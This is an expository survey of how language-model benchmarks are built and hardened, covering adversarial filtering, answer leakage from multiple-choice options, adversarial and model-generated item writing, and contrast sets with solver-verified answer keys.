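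The classifiers were deliberately limited to stylistic features, such as length, common words and how predictable the text was, because style should not determine what happens next in a video. An ending they rejected was therefore very likely to contain a shortcut. But the filter could not remove subtler traces that another model might pick up, and BERT soon scored 86.7%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. It still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Much of the score came from telling machine-written text from human text. Filtering SWAG's original candidate endings again, with BERT as the adversary, never brought its accuracy below about 75%, because the filter could only choose from those candidates and nearly all of them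 had traces that BERT could detect. When the candidates came from GPT, a newer language model, filtering brought BERT's accuracy below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on the final benchmark and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. On the video captions, people at first chose the real ending only 60% of the time after filtering, because the filter had also selected wrong endings that were plausible. Several rounds of human checking and replacement raised this to 94%, and BERT's score rose as well.

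Zellers and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. A model reached 93% within about two years. One of their experiments had suggested that filtering with a smaller model leaves more items that a larger model can solve. BERT-Large scored 63% on WikiHow items filtered with BERT-Base, a model a third of its size, and about 41% on those filtered with BERT-Large itself.

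The endings are also less effective against newer models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues tested ten models with and without the opening text. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. These included wrong answers, which suggests that memorised answer keys are not the main reason for the overlap. All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the opening. A model used to annotate the questions found implausible wrong options in 85% of them, including advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". That text fooled BERT in 2019, but a better language model can rule it out and so find the right answer.

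### Are predictable items shortcut items?

AFLite assumes that an item is predictable mainly because it contains a shortcut. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew which points contained one. They arranged points from two classes in concentric circles, so that no straight line could separate them, and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. A linear classifier could succeed only by using that feature. The filter removed mostly points that had the extra feature. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 74–84% to 51–53%, while the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier, which could learn the circles, fell from 84–97% to 71–91%.

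There is also evidence from real data. RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI items scored 94.1% on the HANS items where the lexical overlap rule misleads, compared with 88.4% after training on all 550,000 items and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. The filtered data also helped with the other two HANS rules, but made little difference on most of the remaining tests. Filtering evidently removed many of the items from which the model learned those rules. But these results are about training data, and they don't show that the filtered items make a better test.

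A model may also solve an item because it has the skill being tested. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that a filter can systematically remove items that test skills the task requires but the adversary model has already mastered. Suppose an arithmetic test is half addition and half long division. Filtering with an adversary that can add but not divide would leave only the division. Scores would fall, and the test could no longer detect a model that is bad at addition.

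AFLite is open to this objection because RoBERTa is given the premise as well as the hypothesis, so an item may be predictable from its meaning rather than from a shortcut. One of the SNLI items it removed has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". Anyone who reads the premise gets this right, but so does the lexical overlap rule, and the predictability score doesn't show which of the two made the item predictable. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. The ten-point fall in the human score is consistent with that, but also with the filtered set having a larger share of disputed answer keys. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on test sets with 18 different adversaries. It tended to keep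 items on which annotators disagreed, and the ranking of models changed with the adversary.

### The limits of balancing

A filter that used ever stronger adversaries would, in the end, remove every pattern that predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this is neither achievable nor desirable. They begin with four tiny reviews:

| Text | Label |
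|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. This meets Gardner and colleagues' standard for a competency problem. But a model can memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does, and it would then be unable to interpret "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require a "very good" review with a negative label, and after that nothing in the text would indicate the label. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts while preserving the meaning.

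Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a dataset should be balanced until no spurious correlations remain. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. A filter would treat these correlations as spurious because they have exceptions, but they are also common sense. Most conversation leaves a great deal unsaid, and readers need defaults like these to fill the gaps. Balancing them away would stop a model from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky do accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

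Their argument is mostly about training data. Models don't need to learn from a test set, so its makers can remove more items. But a test of common sense that excludes everything usually true would measure how well a model handles exceptions, which is a narrower ability than common sense.

### Filtering on part of the item

Hiding part of each item from the adversary addresses some of the objection, because the filter then removes an item only if the visible part is enough to solve it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, do this for benchmarks of questions about images and video. They split a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score. They then remove the highest-scoring questions and repeat the process. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos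 of indoor scenes, training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. The model could learn, for instance, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

Brown and colleagues judge a filter by how much it widens the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, compared with removing the same number of questions at random. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the gap on VSI-Bench was 12.4 points. Removing 54% of the questions widened it to 16.7 with filters written by hand, and to between 14.1 and 14.7 with two automatic versions. Random removal left it at about 12.4. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, filtering out 100 questions did no better than removing 100 at random. When models answered these questions without the image, they mostly used knowledge they already had rather than patterns in the test set.

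The random control is worth copying, because a filtered benchmark always looks different from the original and some of that difference is due to chance. Brown and colleagues also found that their two probes, a language model and a simpler classifier, selected largely different questions for removal, so a set filtered with one may still be solvable by the other.

### A judicial exam filtered against one model

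Ovcharov tested this directly on the 11,990 Ukrainian judicial exam items. The adversary, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each item's four options without the question eight times, in a new random order each time. Items it answered correctly five or more times were removed. Random guessing would meet this threshold on 2.7% of items, or about 330. The filter removed 3,862 items and kept 8,128.

Before filtering, Haiku chose the correct option 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce only 0.2 such items on average. This made filtering look promising, since most of the leak seemed to come from a minority of items. But Haiku was also never right on 3,517 items, about three times as many as guessing would produce. On many of those, it must have consistently favored one of the wrong options. The filter kept these items, so Haiku's score on the final set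 fell to 20.4%, below chance.

Ovcharov then gave the kept items, again without the questions, to 18 held-out models, which had taken no part in the selection. Each model was given the options once, in their published order. The table shows some of the results. The excess is the score minus what position habit alone would produce, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Score without the question (%) | Expected from position habit (%) | Excess (points) |
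|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 25.0 | +1.2 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2 | 24.6 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the adversary) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

The other held-out models all came within 1.6 points of their position habit. For GPT-5.6 and Sonnet, this agrees with the forced-placement test.

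The filter did find items that leak their answers. On a sample of 200 rejected items, eleven of the first twelve held-out models scored between 52% and 79% without the question, so Haiku was not the only model that could answer such items. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on this sample. Averaging its scores on kept and rejected items, weighted by the number of each, gives about 60% for the whole bank. Discarding a third of the items therefore lowered its score without the question by only about nine points.

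The filter did not make the exam harder for GPT-5.6 either. With the question shown, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of kept items and 96.0% on the rejected ones, while Nova Pro scored 58.0% and 73.9%, respectively. Someone who had tested only Nova Pro would have concluded, correctly for that model, that the filter had produced a harder exam with no leak.

Some of the difficulty may also be specific to models that resemble the adversary. On the kept items, ten of the first twelve held-out models chose the same option as Haiku 42–53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were independent. Models that agreed with Haiku more tended to have a larger gap between rejected and kept items (a correlation of 0.89). Without Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always answers A, the correlation falls to 0.58. Phang and colleagues found a clearer effect with AFLite, where models built on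 the adversary's base model did especially badly.

### Was it memory?

The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the strongest models may have memorized them. Ovcharov checked for this in two ways. The first was to include GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023. Its excess was only 1.2 points, but it is also weaker than the models that did well, so this comparison cannot separate memorization from ability.

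The second test hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. An examiner made up that wording, so nobody could derive it from the law. On 406 suitable items, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it nearly word for word 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 6.4% of the time, which suggests that they had seen some of the exam. But when the models answered without seeing the question, they did no better on the items they could reproduce than on the others. For Gemini the difference was −3 points, with an interval from −20 to +14, so memory could still have a moderate effect. The test did not include GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

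Longer reasoning does not explain the excess either. When Sonnet was asked to think step by step, its score rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question shown. With the question hidden, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be random variation. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length on every item and still scored close to chance.

### Replacing the wrong options

If the wrong options give away the answer because they don't read like real law, they could be replaced with options that do. Ovcharov used correct answers to other items in the same legal field as the new wrong options, matching them for type and length. On 197 items, Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

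A score of 16.8% is well below chance, so the options still carried information about the answer. Because Ovcharov chose the new wrong options for their similarity to the question, they resembled one another, and the correct option differed from the rest. Choosing replacements that resembled the correct option reversed the cue without removing it.

Sonnet's score of 16.8% does not by itself support Ovcharov's claim that the new set is as exploitable as the old one because an adversary could invert the model's choices. A player who avoids Sonnet's choice and guesses among the other three options would be right (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. A model that had learned to look for the odd one out might do much better, but a separate test would be needed to show that.

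Having a model write the wrong options may create a different cue. Without the question, Sonnet scored 38.1% on 113 items for which it had written the wrong options, compared with 27.4% on the originals. The intervals overlap, so this is only tentative evidence, but it is easy to avoid using a model from a family that the benchmark will test. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) also used models to write wrong options that are harder to eliminate. Their aim was better training data, and accuracy on medical benchmarks rose by about three points, but that result does not show whether the new options give the answer away.

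### Options with nothing to recognise

The Swiss exam items in LEXam did not need a filter for this leak, because their options only point to statements in the question. The longest is 33 characters, while the median Ukrainian option is 42 characters and makes a legal claim that a model can judge without reading the question. Ovcharov concludes that the format of the options, rather than the subject, determines whether this kind of leak can occur.

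Two exams that also differ in language and law are limited evidence for that, but commonsense benchmarks show the same pattern. Chizhov and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the answer options, without the questions. It scored 49.8% on WinoGrande, where each option is a single word and chance is 50%. It scored 77.1% on PIQA, which also has two options per question, but each describes a way of doing something. AFLite may have helped remove clues from WinoGrande's options, but HellaSwag was also adversarially filtered, and its full-sentence endings still contain clues to the answer.

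Short options remove only one kind of shortcut. The question itself may still contain cues, and many abilities are hard to test with options like "i and iii". When the format suits the ability being tested, though, it protects the benchmark against stronger models in a way that Ovcharov's filter did not.

### Stronger models now and later

In Ovcharov's experiment, several stronger models from three companies still did well on an exam filtered against Haiku. The experiment used one exam and one adversary, so it does not show that every filter fails against every stronger model.

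Ovcharov also conjectures that if the ability to answer without the question keeps growing with general ability, filtering against today's models will not work against later ones, and each new round of filtering will remove the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. Among eleven held-out models, accuracy on rejected items with the question correlated with accuracy on kept items without it (0.81). But two models, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet, account for most of that correlation, and the other nine scored within about three points of one another. The history of SWAG fits the prediction better than the results from these eleven models do, although SWAG's endings came from a weak generator and the Ukrainian options came from human examiners.

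Ovcharov recommends that anyone who still wants to filter use several adversaries from different companies and accept that fewer items will survive. That should catch more leaks than Haiku did alone, but finding out how many more requires testing a strong model from outside the group on the surviving items with the questions removed.

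## Writing and rewriting items until a model fails

A failure filter can only select from existing material, a limit that Zellers and colleagues met with SWAG. Adaptive generation avoids this limit by writing or rewriting items in a loop, using a model's answers to decide each change. But the loop favors any item the model gets wrong, including items with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, which are easy to produce. The value of a benchmark built this way therefore depends largely on who checks the items.

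### People as adversaries

The first large efforts relied on human writers. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie and colleagues gave crowd workers a premise and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again. When a hypothesis fooled the model, other workers checked that the target label was right. The project ran for three rounds, and each later round used a stronger model trained partly on examples from the earlier ones. Dynabench (2021), a web platform by Kiela and colleagues, supported the same process for several language tasks.

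Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, used the Dynabench interface for a randomised experiment on what writing questions against a model adds. They asked 741 workers to read short Wikipedia passages, write five questions about each, and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model involved. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay.

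For every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, they built three sets of equal size. The first held the questions that fooled BERT, the second held a random sample of questions from the workers who were trying to fool it, and the third held a random sample from the workers who had no model to fool. The table shows how RoBERTa, which was not used during the writing, performed on each set after training on the original dataset.

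| Questions | RoBERTa's exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| From the original dataset | 73.5 |
| New, written with no model to fool | 32.7 |
| New, written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 28.6 |
| New, written to fool BERT, and BERT got them wrong | 7.3 |

RoBERTa's score fell 41 points just because different people wrote the questions, without trying to make them hard. It fell another 4 points when the writers tried to fool BERT, and another 21 when only the questions BERT got wrong were kept. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole 66-point drop to the adversarial writers.

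RoBERTa failed almost all the questions that had fooled BERT. The two models had trained on the same data and may have had the same weaknesses, but some of the questions may also have been faulty. Workers could earn the bonus as easily with a wrong answer as with a hard question, and other workers validated only about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by discarding all the work of anyone whose validated questions were wrong at least 20% of the time.

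Early interest in these methods was largely in producing better training data, and the results were mixed. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary new questions by 6 to 9 points on three older adversarial test sets. Across 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial data usually did worse. On the original questions, RoBERTa scored 41.4% after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 51.0% after training on the ordinary ones. It scored 50.6% after training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions, so nearly all of the drop came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT, and very little from writers trying to fool it.

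Wallace and colleagues (2022) found a clearer benefit in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They ran 20 rounds of NLI writing on a small set of passages. Models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary data. The longer series of rounds may explain why the benefit was clearer than in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, which used fixed adversaries, although the tasks and tests also differed.

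These results all come from older models fine-tuned for one task, but they still matter for benchmarks because they show that the questions a model fails are an unrepresentative sample of the task. In the randomised experiment, for example, the adversarial questions more often required numerical reasoning. A score on such a set is weak evidence of how a model would do on the questions people ordinarily ask.

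### Replacing the human writer

Human writers are slow and expensive (the experiment took seven months and about $50,000), so newer systems use language models instead. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested the effect of this change without an adversary. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading benchmarks, CondaQA, which tests what follows from a negation, and DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic over a passage.

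The instructions written for crowd workers produced few valid questions, so they designed new prompts and had the model filter its own output. They tried each prompt on 16 passages. The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but only 88.7% were valid on a larger sample. When a prompt is chosen for a perfect score on a small sample, that score is probably partly luck. For CondaQA, the final share of valid questions was 72.8%.

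Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. For most kinds of item, they more often said the generated version followed the guidelines better. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones.

But the generated items were easier. On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version. On CondaQA, the gain in accuracy ranged from less than a point to 14 points. Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers interpret the guidelines more loosely and add variety, which lowers their marks for compliance but makes the items harder.

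The comparison probably exaggerates the gap for two reasons. The original DROP questions had to be ones that an older model, BiDAF, got wrong, and the generated questions had no such requirement. The generated questions were also included only if an author judged them valid and at least two of three people agreed on the answer, whereas the human-written questions kept their published answer keys. Some of the originals' extra difficulty may therefore come from errors in the questions or keys.

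The ranking of models on CondaQA also changed. Llama 3.3 70B came first of five on the human-written items (51.2%) and last on the generated ones (36.4%) when models got credit for a question only if they answered it correctly for all four versions of a passage. But these percentages imply only about 44 groups of passages in each set, so the standard error of each score is above seven points and the reversal could be chance. The difference in difficulty on DROP is much better supported.

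### ATAD: a teacher, a student and an orchestrator

If a model's first drafts are too easy, an obvious remedy is to send them back until another model fails. Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, automate this in a system called ATAD. Most of its items ask which sentence or option does not fit a text, because of a contradiction, for instance, or a change of tone. Three models take part:

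1. The teacher writes an easy item. The orchestrator approves it or returns it with comments, up to a set number of attempts.
2. The student tries to solve the approved item. If it fails, the item goes into the benchmark.
3. If the student succeeds, the orchestrator reads its explanation and suggests how to make the item harder. The teacher writes a new version, which goes back to the orchestrator and then to the student.
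4. The loop stops when the student fails or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds. It also stops if the teacher repeatedly fails to write a harder version that the orchestrator will approve. In that case the last approved version goes into the benchmark, even though the student has usually solved it.

A finished ATAD benchmark is thus a mixture of items that the student failed and items that the teacher could not make any harder.

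Yoa and colleagues tested what the orchestrator contributes by generating one benchmark with it and one without, using GPT-4o in every role. Four models then answered and reviewed the items in both benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, unchecked items (%) | Accuracy, checked items (%) | Approved, unchecked items (%) | Approved, checked items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 72.4 | 38.1 | 87.1 |
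| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | 72.9 | 55.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 71.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The unchecked items were 4 to 8 points harder, and all four model reviewers rated them lower. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the extra difficulty came from confusing or badly posed items. That is plausible, and a useful warning to anyone who judges a hardening method by how far scores fall. But no person reviewed the items, and the models' approval rates for the unchecked set ranged from 38% to 99%, so their ratings give no reliable estimate of how many items were bad.

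The orchestrator's check is loose. Its prompt includes the answer key, so it only has to decide whether that answer is defensible, which is easier than finding it. For harder versions, the prompt also asks it to be lenient and to accept "minor imperfections". When GPT-4o served as a reviewer, it rejected 13% of the items in a benchmark it had checked as orchestrator.

An item with a correct answer key can also end up testing something other than the intended ability. In one example, the orchestrator rejected a philosophy passage because no sentence clearly stood out. The teacher's replacement, classed as extremely difficult, contained the false claim that Albert Camus based his idea of the absurd on quantum mechanics. The new passage has a clearer answer, but finding it depends at least partly on knowing something about Camus, whereas the task is supposed to test whether a model notices a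 sentence that does not fit its context.

### HARDEN: searching for the lowest score

Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, start from existing benchmark items and rewrite only the input, keeping the answer key fixed. For an item with input x and key y, they search for a new input x′ that minimises

s(x′) = (1/T) Σₜ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

subject to C(x, x′) = 1, R(x′) = 1, V(x′) = 1 and s(x′) > 0.

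Here ŷₜ is the target model's t-th response, so s is its average score over T responses to the same input. C checks correctness, meaning whether x′ still contains the evidence needed to reach y. R checks whether x′ is realistic for its field, and V checks whether x′ is well formed and still runs in the original benchmark.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the variants. It first lists ways to complicate inputs in the field, such as abbreviating the row labels of a financial table or adding irrelevant figures. The search then runs for 4 generations. In each, Claude writes 11 variants of the current input, the checks discard some, and the target model answers each of the rest 10 times. The 5 lowest-scoring inputs survive, and the lowest becomes the starting point for the next generation. If no variant scores lower than the original after 4 generations, the original stays.

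In one example from ContractNLI, a benchmark of non-disclosure agreements, the model has to decide whether the contract requires the recipient to return or destroy confidential information when the agreement ends. The contract does not mention this. The variant adds ceremonial opening clauses and addresses for notices but does not change the operative clauses. The largest target model answered correctly ten times out of ten on the original and three times out of ten on the variant.

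Kumaran and colleagues ran the search on 200 items from each of three benchmarks (FinQA on company reports, PubMedQA on medical abstracts, and ContractNLI), against three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model with reasoning switched off. Accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by 36 points on PubMedQA. The detailed scores show that the 22.7-point drop is from the original items, although the abstract describes it as a reduction relative to simpler rewriting methods.

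In the simpler method, Claude rewrote each item once without seeing the target model's answers. Scores hardly changed on FinQA and ContractNLI and rose by about 4 points on PubMedQA. As with the questions written to fool BERT, trying to make items harder had little effect until someone selected the ones that models failed. Some of the drop in scores under the search may also be luck, because the search keeps the lowest of many scores, each based on ten responses.

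### Can the checks keep up with the search?

Selecting items for failure relies heavily on the correctness check. HARDEN uses one call to Claude to list the facts the answer depends on, and another to look for each of them in the variant. The list comes from the variant's immediate parent, so an error missed in one generation can become part of the reference for the next.

To validate this check, Kumaran and colleagues recruited people who worked in finance or health care. The participants saw 40 pairs of original and rewritten items, half accepted by the check and half rejected, and judged whether the original answer was still correct after the rewrite. A majority of participants accepted 39 of the 40 pairs, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected. Either the check was much too strict or the participants missed real errors, and we can't tell which from the study.

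In a second study, the researchers themselves labelled 25 FinQA pairs, most of them deliberately broken. The check matched their labels on 18 of the 21 pairs they agreed on (85.7%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 95%). It caught all ten errors that a model had introduced on request, but missed two of the seven that people had made by hand. One missed error changed a location but not the numbers, and the other shifted a time period in a table. The evidence on realism is no stronger. For FinQA, participants accepted 60% of both the genuine items and those written by the much older GPT-3.5, while the realism check accepted 90% of the genuine items and none of the GPT-3.5 items.

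Even a small miss rate can let a search produce many broken items. Suppose that one variant in ten is broken and the check misses 12% of those, roughly the rate in the second study (2 of 17). About 1.2% of all variants are then both broken and accepted. Among 44 variants, the probability of at least one such variant is 1 − 0.988⁴⁴, or about 41%. If a broken variant always scored lower than the sound ones, 41% of the finished items would be broken. This is a worst case, but it shows why a check's accuracy on an average variant is a poor guide to the quality of the items a search produces.

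Requiring s(x′) to be above zero offers some protection against rewrites that change the correct answer, because a good model should never match the old key on those. But one accidental match is enough for the variant to pass. A model that gives the old answer by mistake 5% of the time will do so at least once in ten responses with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rule also discards every variant that the target model never solves, including sound ones.

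### CODA-BENCH: asking why nobody solved it

A task that every model fails may be what a benchmark maker wants, or it may be impossible. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) diagnose such failures as part of the loop for creating tasks in *CODA-BENCH*, which tests AI agents that write code to analyse data. An agent receives a question and a file system containing an average of 980 files, and has to find the right data before it can compute the answer.

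The answer keys come from notebooks that data analysts had published on the website Kaggle. The makers pick out a numerical result in a notebook, rerun the code to confirm it, and have a language model write a question to which that result is the answer. They then take four models from different companies. Three try to solve the task, and the remaining one reads their attempts and decides what to do:

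- If all three solve the task, it writes a harder version.
- If one or two solve it, the task goes to human reviewers.
- If none solves it, the model looks for a reason. It repairs a task with a defect, such as missing information, and rewords an ambiguous one.

According to the description, tasks that no model solves because they are truly hard go on to human review, but the pseudocode rejects them. This difference affects how far the answer keys can be trusted. If the pseudocode was followed, at least one model has reached the expected answer to every accepted task without being shown it, which is good evidence that the question leads to that answer. If the description was followed, the only evidence for the answers to the hardest tasks is the reviewers' judgment.

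In the worked example, the first version of a question about television programmes included an instruction to split up the entries in a column called "listed_in". All three models solved it. The next version left out that instruction, and all three solved it again. The last version asked for the "most frequently assigned genres", which no longer resembles the column's name, and one of the three models got it wrong. The computation stayed the same throughout. The rewriting removed help in finding the data, which suits a benchmark about finding data. But removing that help also makes a question more likely to be ambiguous, particularly among hundreds of related files. Rerunning the notebook cannot detect this, because it checks only that the code produces the number, not that the question points to that code.

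Of 1,395 candidate questions, the loop passed 742 unchanged and 411 after revision, and rejected 242. Human reviewers then rejected 144 of the 1,153 that had passed, or about one in eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute such rejections to questions that had become too general. The diagnosis was therefore useful but far from sufficient.

### Who checks the items

| | Writer | Model that has to fail | Checker |
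|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Crowd workers | BERT, later RoBERTa | Other crowd workers |
| ATAD, by default | One model | The same model | The same model |
| HARDEN | Claude Opus 4.8 | A Qwen3.5 model | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| CODA-BENCH | One of four models | The other three | The writer, then people |

In both ATAD and HARDEN, the model that writes the items also checks them. In the ATAD reviews, GPT-4o was the strictest judge of the unchecked items it had written, and Gemini was by far the most lenient. This points against the usual worry that a model will judge its own work too leniently.

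A more serious problem is that the writer and the checker are likely to make the same mistakes. If a model misreads a clause while rewriting a contract, it will probably misread it again while checking. HARDEN runs the check three times with Claude and takes the majority verdict. If three checkers each missed 12% of the broken variants independently, a majority of them would miss only about 4%. But in the second validation study, all three calls gave the same verdict in all three cases where the check was wrong. The calls went to the same model at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, so the second and third added little information.

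Yoa and colleagues tried ATAD with a Claude model as teacher, Gemini as student and GPT-4o as orchestrator. The scores were similar to those on the benchmarks where one model filled every role, which Yoa and colleagues take as a sign that the method is stable. But similar scores don't show that a checker from another family lets through the same number of bad items. Checking this would require people to review samples from both versions.

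A checker that has to solve an item gives better evidence than one that only reads it. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *A Matter of TASTE*, which generates tasks for customer-service agents, such as changing a flight booking. Before making a task harder, they give an agent the correct steps in shuffled order with some details blanked out, and keep the task only if the agent can complete it. The hints make success likely on any solvable task, so failure is a fairly good sign of a defect. But they then make the simulated customer vaguer and add misleading records, and success on the plain version does not by itself show that the final version is still fair.

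Human checkers are not necessarily better. Participants in the HARDEN study approved nearly everything, but the CODA-BENCH reviewers, who had a specific list of requirements, rejected an eighth of what the models had passed. A reasonable minimum for an adaptive loop is to have a solver from a different model family answer each item without seeing the key, then have people work out the answer themselves before comparing it with the key. Much of this checking is unnecessary when items are changed by a rule that guarantees the new answer.

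## Changing items while keeping the answer provably right

A benchmark maker can start with changes whose effect on the answer is known and then measure how hard the new items are, instead of searching for failures and checking the answer keys afterwards. The new answers are only as reliable as their source, which may be an expert's judgment or a program that computes the answer.

### Contrast sets

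To make a contrast set, an expert takes an item from an existing test and makes small edits that usually change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues did this for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). In one original item, the model sees two photographs and has to say whether a sentence about two similar dogs facing each other is true. It is true, but changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats makes it false. Keeping the sentence but replacing a photograph with a similar one also makes it false.

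The edits change the answer but keep most of the original wording, including any cues in it. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer before and after a photograph is replaced, so it cannot be right both times. The score, called contrast consistency, therefore gives credit only when the model is right on every item in the set.

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because watching a model's answers would bias the edits towards that model's weaknesses. They recommend that a dataset's makers list the phenomena it should cover and write the edits themselves. For many of the datasets, writing about 1,000 edited items took roughly one person-week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests, although nobody had selected items because models failed them.

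Only part of that decline is due to shortcuts. Some edits to the reading benchmark DROP added reasoning steps, which makes a question legitimately harder. Consistency scores also fall because they require every answer in a set to be right. A model that gets 90% of items right, with independent errors, will get all four items in a set right only 66% of the time. A high score proves little, because a few edits cannot cover every way of changing an item. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can reveal that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has it.

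They also doubted that anyone could automate such edits, because a rule that reliably changes the answer usually requires a system that can already do the task. Such systems do exist in logic and mathematics.

### Answers from a solver

The easiest way to get a computed answer is to start with a formal problem and turn it into text. GSM-Symbolic, for example, fills templates of school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. But the text then follows a structure that someone chose in advance, and part of the difficulty of a real problem is working out its structure.

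In *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, and language models made them harder by adding branches, distracting facts and further questions. Two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5, independently translated each finished item into variables and constraints. A logic solver, not the models that rewrote the problems, then produced the answer key by computing which situations the constraints allow and, from those, the answer to each question.

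The solver's answer is provably right for the translation, but the translation may be wrong. *HyperLogic* cites an audit by Brunello and colleagues that found errors in 42.5% of the translations in FOLIO, an earlier logic benchmark. To catch such errors, *HyperLogic* looked for situations that the constraints allowed but the text ruled out, a sign that a constraint was missing. It also removed constraints one at a time. If removing one allowed a new situation that fit the text, that constraint had been too strict. A human expert reviewed the evidence, and *HyperLogic* released an item only if its two corrected translations gave the same answers.

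This lets authors write items they cannot solve themselves. On the 100 items of HyperLogic-Hard, no model scored above 16% without tools, and the best score was 57% when models could write code and use the makers' logic library. The easier set, HyperLogic-Base, has 195 items with an average of 4.7 questions each, and a model gets credit for an item only if it answers every question correctly. The makers also report accuracy on individual questions, which shows the effect of this rule. The last column below gives the item score expected if errors were independent and every item had the average number of questions.

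| Accuracy (%) | Original problems | Base, separate questions | Base, whole items | Whole items if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude did slightly better on the separate Base questions than on the original problems, so their 12-point drop on whole items comes from having to get several questions right at once. The rewriting may still have affected these two models, because some of the added questions may have been easy. Kimi and GLM did worse on the separate questions as well as on whole items, although GLM ran out of output space before giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 runs.

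Every model got more whole items right than it would have if its errors were independent, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same items. Multiplying accuracies therefore overstates how much all-or-nothing scoring lowers scores, at least here.

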